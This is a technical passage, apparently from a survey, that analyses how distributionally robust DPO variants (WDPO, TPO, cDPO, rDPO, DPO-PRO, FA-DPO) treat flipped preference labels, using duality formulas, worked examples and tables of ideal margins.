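The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so an algorithm cannot search it directly. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, use a duality formula that replaces this search with one over a single number λ:

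worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρᵖ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)ᵖ] }.

Here zᵢ is an observed pair, z is anything the adversary could turn it into, and p is the order of the distance. λ is the penalty per unit of transport, measured in units of loss. The square bracket is the loss after a change minus the penalty for that change, and the adversary chooses the best change for each pair separately, which may be no change at all. The term λρᵖ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget, and the minimisation finds the λ at which the adversary's changes fit that budget. The formula requires a loss that grows no faster than dᵖ, since otherwise a few very long moves could make the worst-case loss infinite.

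The three pairs A, B and C from the earlier examples have margins of 2, 1 and −1 and an average loss of 0.58. The transport cost is 1 for flipping a label and 2 for changing one comparison into another, and the radius ρ is 1/3. At λ = 1.5, flipping A's label raises its loss by 2 and incurs a penalty of 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. No other change gives a net gain, because flipping B raises its loss by only 1 with the same penalty, flipping C lowers its loss, and changing one comparison into another incurs a penalty of 3. The average in the formula is therefore 0.58 + 0.5/3 = 0.75, and adding λρ = 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 1.25.

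This is the average loss on a dataset with A's label flipped. If C's recorded label is wrong, the correct dataset is in the same ball, but the adversary does not choose it because its average loss is only 0.25. Training on the worst-case loss then uses a dataset in which both A and C have wrong labels.

### Logistic regression as the exact case

For a log-linear policy one can solve the inner maximisation exactly. Xu and colleagues show in an appendix that the margin of such a policy depends only on the difference v between the two answers' feature vectors. If y is +1 when the label favours answer 1 and −1 when it favours answer 2, then

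M = y⟨w, v⟩, where w = β(θ − θ_ref)

and θ and θ_ref are the parameters of the policy and the reference. Minimising DPO's loss is then logistic regression of the label on v, with no intercept. The result of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, which uses distance of order 1, therefore applies directly.

The derivation treats the two kinds of change in turn. The logistic loss never has a slope steeper than 1, so moving v by a distance t raises the loss by at most ‖w‖t. (This assumes Euclidean distance. Other norms replace ‖w‖ with the dual norm.) If λ is at least ‖w‖, no move is profitable. If λ is smaller, a long enough move brings unlimited profit, so the minimisation never chooses such a λ. Flipping a label raises the loss by M and costs λκ. The worst-case loss is therefore

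min over λ ≥ ‖w‖ of { λρ + mean of φ(Mᵢ) + mean of max(0, Mᵢ − λκ) }.

When κ is infinite, the last term disappears and the best λ is ‖w‖, which leaves

mean of φ(Mᵢ) + ρ‖w‖.

This is ordinary regularised logistic regression, with the radius as the regularisation coefficient. In DPO the penalty is ρβ‖θ − θ_ref‖, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. The penalty does not depend on the labels, and flipped labels keep the same weight relative to correct ones as in plain DPO.

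Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret κ as trust in the labels. An infinite κ means that the labels are exact, an assumption they consider untenable in most applications. Gao and colleagues extend the norm penalty to a wider class of losses, including non-convex ones, but also assume exact labels. They defend this assumption for tasks such as ImageNet, where they take the images to be correctly labelled, but it is much harder to defend for preference data.

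The norm penalty is also exact only when the features are unbounded, because the adversary approaches the worst case by moving a tiny share of the data very far. Xu and colleagues assume feature vectors of length at most 1, so the difference between any two has length at most 2. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Hypothetical flips and real ones

With a finite κ, each unit of budget raises the average loss by up to ‖w‖ if the adversary uses it to move features, and by M/κ if the adversary uses it to flip a pair with margin M. Flipping is therefore worthwhile only for pairs with M > κ‖w‖, and the adversary flips the pair with the largest margin first. The table shows the result for the three example pairs when ‖w‖ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, now with the logistic-regression ground cost.

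| Price of a flip, κ | λ | Adversary's choice | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Flip 30% of A's weight | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | Flip 20% of A's weight | 0.72 |
| Above 2 | 1 | Move features only | 0.68 |

When the adversary uses its whole budget on flips, it flips a share ρ/κ of the data, choosing the pairs where the policy agrees most confidently with the label. If the policy has learnt the general pattern, a mislabelled pair has a negative margin. Correcting its label would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves it unchanged. With a finite κ, the adversary therefore adds hypothetical flips without undoing the real ones.

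This caps confidence during training. Once a pair's margin exceeds λκ, its term in the loss becomes φ(−M) − λκ, which is the loss for the opposite label minus a constant, so the gradient pushes the margin back down. A wrongly labelled pair with a margin of −2 is below the cap, so it keeps its full DPO weight of 0.88.

A policy that memorises wrong labels is too confident about them, so capping confidence might seem useful against label noise. Suppose that 10% of the labels are flipped. One policy has memorised every recorded label with a margin of 2. Another has not learned the wrong labels, and has margins of 2 on the correct pairs and −2 on the flipped ones. The worst-case column assumes ρ = 0.1κ, just enough to flip 10% of the labels, and a κ low enough that flips use the whole budget.

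| Policy | Loss on recorded labels | Worst-case loss | Loss on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the flips | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Resisted the flips | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The correct dataset is in the ball, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under correct labels. This bound is exact for the first policy but four times too high for the second, so the worst-case loss ranks the two policies in the wrong order, by the same margin of 0.2 as plain DPO.

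A best-case loss over the same ball would relabel the pairs that the policy contradicts most strongly, such as C in the three-pair example. It would have the same trade-off as Dr. DPO. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues calculate best cases over a Wasserstein ball, but they use them as lower confidence limits on a classifier's error rate and train the classifier on the worst case.

The robust problem is manageable for logistic regression. With 1,000 training examples, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solved it in 9.2 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for the ordinary version. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) develops a specialised gradient-based solver. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) keeps the label-flip penalty κ but restricts the adversary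 to distributions that are close to two datasets at once. For preference data, a second dataset with carefully checked labels could rule out many of the hypothetical flips.

### WDPO's gradient penalty

A large language model has no closed-form solution of this kind, so WDPO's algorithm approximates the worst-case loss. The approximation follows from the duality formula with p = 2. Let gᵢ be the length of the gradient of pair i's loss with respect to the data point. Moving the point by a small distance t raises the loss by about gᵢt and costs λt². The best distance is gᵢ/(2λ), which brings a profit of gᵢ²/(4λ). If G is the root mean square of the gᵢ, the penalty is the smallest value of

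λρ² + G²/(4λ).

The minimum is at λ = G/(2ρ), where the expression equals ρG. The approximate loss is therefore

WDPO loss = mean of φ(Mᵢ) + ρ × √(mean of gᵢ²).

The gradient here is taken with respect to the data, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is a problem for text because text consists of discrete tokens. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022), the published and more general version of the 2017 paper, defines the slope of a loss on spaces without isolated points. If different texts are always at least some fixed distance apart, every text is an isolated point.

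In another appendix, Xu and colleagues explain that they take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, where each token has already become a vector. The adversary therefore makes small changes to these vectors, and the changed vectors generally do not correspond to any real text. The size of the penalty also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding vector and adjusting the later layers to keep the model's outputs the same would halve the gradients.

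Xu and colleagues include the label in the data point when they define the worst-case loss, but their algorithm does not change it. The algorithm takes each pair as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Flipping the label would mean swapping the two answers, which is usually a large jump in embedding space, so in practice WDPO behaves as if κ were infinite.

The appendix does not specify whether the frozen reference model also receives the changed embeddings. This matters most at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical. If both models receive the changed embeddings, the margin and the penalty stay at zero. If only the policy receives them, the penalty is positive from the first step.

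The training code also departs from the formula by dropping the square root. The root depends on an average over many pairs, so small batches on each processor made the penalty noisy, as they did KLDPO's weights. Xu and colleagues therefore use

loss on pair i = φ(Mᵢ) + ρₒgᵢ²,

where ρₒ is a fixed coefficient. They justify this as an upper bound, because √x < x when x is greater than 1. If the mean squared gradient is below 1, the inequality reverses and the new penalty is weaker than the original.

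The duality formula offers a better justification. With a fixed multiplier λ on transport, the adversary's average net gain is G²/(4λ), which equals the squared penalty if λ = 1/(4ρₒ). The code thus fixes the multiplier instead of the radius, much as KLDPO fixes its temperature. With ρₒ = 0.01, one of the two values that Xu and colleagues report, λ = 25. The implied radius is 2ρₒG, so it changes with G during training. If G is 0.5, the radius is 0.01.

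Logistic regression shows how the squared penalty treats flipped labels. There gᵢ = σ(−Mᵢ)‖w‖, and differentiating the penalty gives two effects. The first multiplies the pair's ordinary DPO gradient by

1 + 2ρₒ‖w‖²σ(M)σ(−M).

This factor is the same for M and −M, so a flipped pair with a margin of −2 has 7.4 times the weight of a correct pair with a margin of 2, exactly as in DPO. KLDPO would increase this ratio and Dr. DPO would reduce it. The second effect pulls the policy towards the reference in proportion to σ(−M)², so the pull from the flipped pair is about 55 times as strong. Part of WDPO's response to an implausible label is therefore to move the policy closer to the reference overall. A language model's gradients are more complicated, so these figures are only a guide.

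The penalty takes a lot of computation because each training step needs one gradient with respect to the embeddings and another with respect to the parameters. Xu and colleagues cite this as a limitation, and for their 8-billion-parameter model they trained only DPO and KLDPO.

### The clean data lie outside the ball

Gao and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that, for the Wasserstein distance of order 2 and under conditions on the loss, the error of the gradient approximation is of order ρ² with high probability. Xu and colleagues apply this result with a radius proportional to 1/√n, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For 10,000 pairs and a proportionality constant of 1, the radius is 0.01.

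This result concerns small changes. The gradient at a data point describes how the loss changes at points arbitrarily close to it, but a point with the opposite label is always at least κ away. The gradient would therefore not capture a label flip even if the algorithm had kept the label as a separate coordinate.

An exact solution would also flip few labels at such a small radius. Under order 2, a flip incurs a penalty of λκ². With λ = 25, as calculated above, and κ = 1, a flip would be worthwhile only for a pair with a margin above about 25, where the policy already gives the label a probability of more than 99.999999%. The approximation therefore loses little at this radius. The limitation is that the ball is too small to represent a realistic amount of label noise.

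In an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, flipping a share ε of the labels uses εκ² of the budget ρ², so at most a share ρ²/κ² can be flipped. If ρ = 1/√n and κ = 1, this share is 1/n, which is one of the n pairs, however large the dataset is.

| Number of pairs | Radius 1/√n | Labels the ball allows to flip | Wrong labels at a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |
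| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 100,000 |

If relabelling is the shortest way to turn the corrupted dataset into the clean one, the distance between them is κ√ε. For κ = 1 and a flip rate of 10%, this is 0.32. The distance does not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike sampling error, for which a radius of 1/√n is suitable.

Sampling error alone can call for a larger ball. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a radius that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the ball contains the distribution behind the training sample. For d features and a large number n of examples, this radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.01 for two features, 0.40 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. Containing the distribution is sufficient but not necessary for good performance on new data, so a smaller radius may still work well. When labels are flipped at random, however,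 the distribution behind the sample includes the flips, so the guarantee covers performance on new data with the same kind of errors.

Enlarging WDPO's ball to a radius of 0.32 would bring the clean data inside, but the gradient approximation is unreliable at that distance. Solving the larger problem exactly would not help either. If G were still 0.5, λ would fall to about 0.8, and flipping a pair would raise the loss by more than the transport penalty when its margin exceeded roughly 0.8. The policy already ranks these pairs as labelled, so the exact solution would again add hypothetical flips and leave the real ones in place. Lowering κ to 0.03 at a radius of 0.01 has the same effect, because it lets the adversary flip more labels without changing which flips raise the loss. Any protection WDPO offers against wrong labels must therefore come from its penalty acting as a general regulariser,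 which makes individual labels harder to memorise.

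## Ambiguity sets on the label alone

WDPO's algorithm perturbs the text of a comparison but not its label. The losses in this section instead keep the answers as recorded and let the adversary change the probability that the label favours one of them. The worst case over labels then has a closed form for each pair, and evaluating it adds almost no computation to plain DPO.

### The case for fixing prompts and answers

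In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that only the label in a preference pair needs this protection. Developers draw prompts from a known pool and usually generate the answers with the reference model, so collecting more data reduces the uncertainty about both. But a larger dataset of the same kind also contains more of the same labelling mistakes by annotators and AI judges, so the distance between clean and corrupted data does not shrink, as the previous section showed.

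Kim and colleagues also object that a ball over whole comparisons is too conservative, because the adversary can put weight on very unlikely prompts and answers. Guarding against these makes the policy perform worse on ordinary requests. This criticism fits KLDPO and WDPO but not Dr. DPO, which uses a favourable-case loss. Kim and colleagues apply it to Dr. DPO as well, and in their appendix they write Dr. DPO's loss with a plus sign in the exponent, which is KLDPO's formula.

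Fixing the prompts is a drawback because users may ask for things that the training prompts did not cover. Jian and Yang therefore fix only the answers, arguing that an offline dataset has already determined them. Their method, TPO, has separate radii for the mix of user groups, the prompts and the labels. The prompt part perturbs embeddings, as WDPO does, but only those of the prompt. Setting the group and prompt radii to zero leaves a loss that is robust to label changes alone.

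### TPO's loss on a single label

A recorded label puts all its probability on one answer. If a flip costs 1, the Wasserstein distance from this label to any other distribution over the two labels is the probability t that the other distribution gives to the opposite label. A ball of radius ρ therefore contains every t from 0 to ρ. Since φ(−M) − φ(M) = M, the expected loss is

(1 − t)φ(M) + tφ(−M) = φ(M) + tM.

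When M is positive, the adversary chooses t = ρ. When M is negative, a flip would lower the loss, so the adversary chooses t = 0. The result is

TPO label loss = φ(M) + ρ × max(M, 0).

For positive M the derivative is ρ − σ(−M), which is zero at

M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

This ideal margin is 2.20 at ρ = 0.1, 1.39 at ρ = 0.2, and zero once ρ reaches one half. In their tests on general benchmarks, Jian and Yang use radii between 0.005 and 0.05, which correspond to ideal margins from 5.29 down to 2.94.

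Under TPO, each pair has its own budget, whereas the Wasserstein ball over the whole dataset lets the adversary concentrate its budget on a few pairs. In the example with pairs A, B and C, a radius of 1/3 for the whole-dataset ball lets the adversary flip A's label completely, for a worst-case loss of 1.25. Under TPO, the same radius lets it flip only a third of A's label and a third of B's, for a worst-case loss of 0.92. This makes the loss less conservative, but it also prevents the adversary from fully correcting a wrong label at any radius below 1. As with the whole-dataset ball, the adversary would not make that correction anyway when the policy contradicts the label.

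### The link to label smoothing

TPO's label loss is close to an older technique. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and gives the remaining ε to the other answer. Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)φ(M) + εφ(−M) = φ(M) + εM.

With ε = ρ, cDPO's loss equals TPO's label loss whenever M is positive. When the policy contradicts the label, TPO reduces to plain DPO, while cDPO's extra term is negative and lowers the loss. In the terms used for Dr. DPO and KLDPO, cDPO takes the worst case over the label where the policy agrees with it and the favourable case where the policy disagrees.

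The gradients show that this does little to reduce the weight on wrong labels. Suppose ε = ρ = 0.1 and the policy ranks every comparison correctly with a margin of 2. DPO gives a correct label a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88, which is 7.4 times as much. Both cDPO and TPO cut the weight on the correct label to 0.02. The flipped label keeps a weight of 0.78 under cDPO and its full 0.88 under TPO, so the ratio rises to 41 and 46 respectively. The largest proportional cut is to the labels that the policy has already learnt, most of which are correct.

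A finite ideal margin limits the damage from memorisation. With one label per comparison, DPO has no finite ideal margin, whereas the ideal margin for TPO with ρ = 0.1 is 2.20. The same limit applies to correctly labelled comparisons, so the policy is less confident about all comparisons.

### An example with 20% of labels flipped

Suppose that answer 1 is clearly better, so every faithful label favours it, but 20% of the labels for this comparison are flipped. The DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If all the labels were faithful, the optimal margin would be unlimited.

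If ρ equals the true flip rate of 0.2, a policy with a positive margin agrees with 80% of the labels, and the adversary moves a fifth of their weight, or 16% of the total, to the opposite side. The adversary leaves the other 20% alone because they already contradict the policy. The effective flip share becomes 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, and the ideal margin falls to log(0.64/0.36) = 0.58. Under cDPO, smoothing also moves a fifth of the flipped labels back, for a flip share of 0.32 and an ideal margin of 0.75. The noise had already made DPO's margin too small, and both losses shrink it further.

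A favourable-case loss over TPO's ball would instead move a fifth of the contradicting labels towards the policy. The share favouring answer 1 would rise to 0.84 and the ideal margin to 1.66. Both changes are in the right direction but fall far short of correcting the labels.

When a comparison has many labels and a share q of them favours answer 1, TPO's ideal policy satisfies σ(M) = q(1 − ρ) if this product is above one half. cDPO's ideal policy satisfies σ(M) = q(1 − 2ε) + ε, which applies the formula for uniform flips a second time. The table shows the ideal margins when 20% of labels are flipped and ρ = ε = 0.2. As before, p is the true probability of preferring answer 1.

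| p | Recorded share q | Clean margin | DPO | cDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | unlimited | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The zero in the last column is exact. If the recorded majority is 62.5% or less, TPO at ρ = 0.2 has an ideal margin of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the comparison. When 20% of labels are flipped, this happens on every comparison where at most 71% of faithful labels favour the better answer. cDPO also shrinks the margins on these comparisons, but never to zero.

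### DPO-PRO and soft preference scores

TPO starts from a label that is certain and allows some doubt about it. DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, starts from a soft score q, such as 0.7 when seven out of ten votes favour answer 1. The adversary may replace q with any probability u that satisfies

(u − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions over the label. Since q(1 − q) is the variance of a single vote, the adversary can move the score by √ρ standard deviations of one vote, or 0.32 standard deviations at ρ = 0.1.

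Let M be the margin in favour of answer 1. The expected loss is uφ(M) + (1 − u)φ(−M), a straight line in u, so the worst case is at one end of the allowed interval. If M is positive, the adversary lowers the score to q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or to zero if that expression is negative. If M is negative, it raises the score by the same amount, up to a limit of 1. Apart from these limits, the loss is

DPO-PRO loss = qφ(M) + (1 − q)φ(−M) + √(ρq(1 − q)) × |M|.

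The first two terms are the DPO loss for a soft label. The last term penalises confidence in either direction, most heavily when q is near one half.

The penalty has a kink at M = 0, which produces a range of scores with an ideal margin of exactly zero. For positive M, the derivative of the loss is σ(M) − q + √(ρq(1 − q)). If this is already positive at M = 0, raising the margin can't lower the loss. The same argument applies to negative margins, so the ideal margin is zero whenever

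|q − ½| ≤ √(ρq(1 − q)), which simplifies to |q − ½| ≤ ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)).

Kim and colleagues test three values of ρ. This range runs from 0.35 to 0.65 at ρ = 0.1, from 0.41 to 0.59 at ρ = 0.03, and from 0.46 to 0.54 at ρ = 0.008. Outside the range, the penalty reduces the margin by an amount that depends on the score.

| Score q | DPO's ideal margin | DPO-PRO's ideal margin, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 |
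| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.14 |

Flips push scores towards one half and therefore into this range. With 30% flips, DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 has a non-zero ideal margin only when the true preference is above about 88%. With 60% flips, every score is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the ideal policy stays at the reference on every training pair. Plain DPO would instead learn reversed preferences, which is worse, and this probably helps explain why DPO-PRO did better at this noise level.

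Each training step computes the worst-case score, treats it as a constant and takes the ordinary DPO gradient. Kim and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which allows it when the worst case is unique. They claim it is unique because the problem is linear in u, but when the margin M is zero, every u gives the same loss. All pairs start training at this margin, and pairs with scores near one half should stay there. The exception probably matters little in practice, because any step away from zero makes the worst case unique and, for pairs with scores near one half, pushes the margin back towards zero.

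The chi-squared divergence is a choice of convenience. With KL divergence, the worst-case score solves

u log(u/q) + (1 − u) log((1 − u)/(1 − q)) = ρ.

This equation has no closed-form solution, but it has only one unknown, so a standard root-finding routine solves it quickly. The KL and chi-squared results are similar. For q = 0.8, a KL radius of 0.05 lowers the score to 0.665, and a chi-squared radius of 0.1 lowers it to 0.674.

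### Where the soft scores come from

Most preference datasets have a single yes-or-no label per pair, so q is 0 or 1. The variance q(1 − q) is then zero, so the adversary cannot change the score and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. A KL ball has the same limitation here as it did for whole comparisons. TPO's Wasserstein ball avoids it because every flipped label is a finite distance from the original.

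Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing single labels first, so that 1 becomes 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary lowers the smoothed label from 0.9 to 0.805 when the policy agrees with the label and raises it to 0.995 when the policy disagrees. The resulting loss is almost the same as TPO's label loss with a radius of 0.195, so it also adds caution without correcting anything.

To do more than this, DPO-PRO needs real soft scores. They can come from averaging several annotators' votes, from asking an AI judge repeatedly, from the probabilities a judge assigns to each verdict, or from the reward gap in a reward model. For a public-health task, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about each pair ten times.

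With all these sources, the size of the penalty depends on how divided the votes are, which is a poor guide to error. A judge biased towards long answers may prefer the worse answer 95% of the time. DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 lowers this score of 0.95 only to 0.88, which leaves an ideal margin of 2.0 in favour of the wrong answer. Asking the judge ten times does not reveal the bias, because it measures only consistency. DPO-PRO was motivated partly by errors from AI judges, but it protects least against the errors they make consistently.

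The number of votes does not enter the formula either. If three annotators agree, q = 1 and there is no penalty, although three votes would agree 52% of the time even if the true preference were 80%. At ρ = 0.1, splits of 2 to 1 and 200 to 100 both give an ideal margin of only 0.07, although the second is much stronger evidence.

### Subtracting the effect of flips

rDPO, the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, is not a distributionally robust method. It assumes uniform flips at a known rate ε and removes their average effect:

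rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)φ(M) − εφ(−M)] / (1 − 2ε) = φ(M) − εM/(1 − 2ε).

The extra term has the opposite sign to cDPO's. Where cDPO discourages a large margin, rDPO rewards one.

To see that the loss is unbiased, take a comparison whose correct label has margin M. The label survives with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise the recorded label has margin −M. The average rDPO loss is

(1 − ε)[φ(M) − εM/(1 − 2ε)] + ε[φ(−M) + εM/(1 − 2ε)].

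The φ terms add up to φ(M) + εM and the remaining terms add up to −εM, so the total is φ(M), the DPO loss on the correct label. For any fixed policy, the average rDPO loss on noisy labels therefore equals the average DPO loss on clean labels, and the ideal margins are those in the "clean margin" column of the earlier table.

This correction works only on average. On each pair, rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's gradient weight, whether the label is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that flipped labels produce larger updates in the wrong direction than under DPO or cDPO. They rely on most labels being correct.

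The added weight does not shrink as the margin grows, so the loss on a single label has no lower limit. This is a risk for datasets with one label per pair. The unbiasedness result holds for a policy chosen independently of the flips, so it does not cover a network that has memorised the recorded labels. With ε = 0.4, rDPO keeps pushing the policy towards a memorised wrong label with a weight of at least 2, twice the largest weight DPO can give any pair.

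The two corrections are easy to confuse in software. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, describes one "label smoothing" setting that controls both cDPO and rDPO. A value of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each gradient weight under cDPO but adds 0.125 under rDPO.

### Flip rates near one half

At ε = ½ the rDPO formula divides by zero. No correction is possible at this rate, because half of the recorded labels favour each answer whatever the true preference is. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* accepts only values below 0.5 for rDPO. If more than half of the labels are wrong, swapping every label brings the error rate below one half.

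The loss becomes very noisy well before that point. The flips cause a standard deviation of |M|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). For a margin of 2, this is 0.75 at a flip rate of 10% and 4.9 at 40%, compared with a clean loss of 0.13. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance stays bounded for the loss before it is divided by 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the division does not change which policy is best, but it shrinks the differences in average loss between policies along with the noise, so those differences are no easier to detect.

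Their error bound has the same dependence. For log-linear policies, the shortfall in reward compared with the optimal policy is, with high probability, at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. The result assumes that ε is known, that the parameters are bounded, and that the reference model's answers vary in every direction of the feature space. It also hides a factor of order exp(β)/β, as well as one for how well the answers cover the feature space. The bound on the parameter error extends to neural networks, but there it includes a term that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

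The bound implies that matching DPO's guarantee on clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. The multiplier is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise between 20% and 40%, counting ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. If all of that noise were random flipping, a dataset with 40% noise would need to be nine times as large as one with 20%.

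### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Developers rarely know ε. Let ε̂ be the rate they assume. Repeating the calculation of the ideal margin with ε̂ in the loss and ε in the data gives

2σ(M) − 1 = (2p − 1)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε̂).

If ε̂ = ε, then σ(M) = p, as it should. If the right-hand side reaches 1, no finite ideal margin exists. The table gives the ideal margins when the true flip rate is 20%.

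| Assumed flip rate | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.4 | 1.39 | unlimited | unlimited |

Underestimating the flip rate is fairly safe, since it leaves part of DPO's shrinkage in place. Overestimating it is much worse, because the ideal margin becomes unbounded as soon as the assumed rate reaches the share of labels that favour the less popular answer. For p = 0.99 that share is 20.6%, so an overestimate of less than one percentage point is enough. As long as the assumed rate is below one half, a wrong guess does not change which answer the ideal policy prefers.

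Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε̂ by cross-validation. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown, they tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy is an indirect guide because it depends only on the sign of the margin, and the ideal sign is the same for every ε̂. The differences they measured must come from limited data and the way training proceeded, so the most accurate value may not be the one closest to the true flip rate.

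A flip rate that is correct on average can also be wrong for every comparison. In the earlier example of patterned noise, 15% of comparisons had a flip rate of 0.6 and the rest 0.01, for an average of about 0.1. With ε̂ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, rDPO's ideal margin on the nearly clean comparisons is 4.60, more than twice the correct 2.20. On the badly corrupted ones it is −0.41, further in the wrong direction than DPO's −0.32.

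Xu and colleagues criticise cDPO and rDPO for using one rate for all pairs. Their own loss, FA-DPO, estimates a rate for each pair and puts it into the exact likelihood of the recorded label:

FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(M) + εσ(−M)].

Chowdhury and colleagues considered this likelihood with a single ε and rejected it because its average over noisy labels differs from the clean DPO loss. The loss values do differ, but the optimal margin is still correct because the expression in brackets matches the recorded share of labels exactly when σ(M) = p, as under rDPO. The two losses differ in how they weight implausible labels. The table shows the gradient weights when ε and ρ are 0.1.

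| Loss | Policy agrees, M = 2 | Policy disagrees, M = −2 | Policy strongly disagrees, M = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| TPO, label part | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| FA-DPO | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Like Dr. DPO, FA-DPO gives almost no weight to a label that is very improbable under the policy, whereas rDPO gives that label more weight than any other. With limited data, this difference may matter more than unbiasedness, provided that the labels that are improbable under the policy are in fact likely to be wrong.

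Estimating the flip rates is harder. Xu and colleagues use answer length, the answers' probabilities under the policy and the size of the policy's own margin. They first train the policy for a while on the recorded labels, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. *RE-PO* instead infers the probability that each label is correct with expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for estimating hidden variables. Labels alone do not determine the flip rate. If 74% of a comparison's labels favour answer 1, the true preference could be 90% with a flip rate of 20%, or 74% with no flips. Any method that distinguishes these cases has to assume something about which pairs annotators get wrong.

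## What the theorems assume and prove

Most of the theorems published for these losses bound estimation error, which is the distance between the policy obtained by minimising a loss on n pairs and the policy that unlimited data of the same kind would give. Xu and colleagues prove such bounds for WDPO and KLDPO, and Jian and Yang prove one for TPO. None of these results compares the fitted policy with the one that correct labels would have produced. Wu and colleagues claim a guarantee about correct data for Dr. DPO, but a sign error in the proof reverses it.

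### The assumptions

Xu and colleagues' theorems assume a log-linear policy with d features per answer. As before, the difference v between two answers' feature vectors has length at most 2. The parameter vector θ has length at most B, so any two permitted parameter vectors are at most 2B apart. The proof also assumes that the reference policy belongs to the same class, so no margin can exceed 4βB.

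The proof relies on the DPO loss being convex in θ, which is true of a log-linear policy because its margin is linear in θ. Xu and colleagues say that the analysis extends to sufficiently smooth neural networks, but the loss is generally not convex for these, so the extension would need a further argument.

The training pairs must also be independent draws from a single unknown distribution, which is the nominal distribution in the theorems. A dataset with several pairs from the same prompt violates the independence assumption to some degree.

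The most demanding assumption is coverage, which requires a constant c > 0 such that the average of (u·v)² is at least c for every unit vector u in feature space and every distribution in the ball. (Xu and colleagues call this constant λ, but here λ is the adversary's multiplier.) Without coverage, some change in θ would leave every margin the same, so the data could not determine θ. Since v has length at most 2, the averages for d perpendicular directions add up to at most 4, so c cannot exceed 4/d.

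Large balls make coverage hard to satisfy. Deleting a share s of the comparisons gives a distribution at a KL divergence of −log(1 − s) from the original, so a KL ball of radius 0.223 contains every distribution formed by deleting up to 20% of them. If a feature is non-zero in fewer than 20% of comparisons, the adversary can delete all of those comparisons, and coverage fails. A feature that marks medical questions would probably be that rare in a general dataset.

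In an order-2 Wasserstein ball, the adversary can remove a direction by subtracting each comparison's component along it. This moves the distribution by the root mean square of those components, which is √c₀ for the weakest direction, where c₀ is the coverage of the nominal distribution. The radius must therefore stay below √c₀ for coverage to hold. If c₀ is 0.1, the limit is 0.32. In the previous calculation for WDPO, undoing a 10% flip rate also required a radius of 0.32 when each flip covered a distance of 1, so in this example coverage fails at the radius where the clean data enter the ball.

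### Convergence rates

Let θₙ be the parameters that minimise the worst-case loss around a sample of n pairs, and θ^W those that minimise it around the nominal distribution. Xu and colleagues' theorem for WDPO states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θₙ − θ^W‖² ≤ K√(8 log(2/δ)) / (γc√n).

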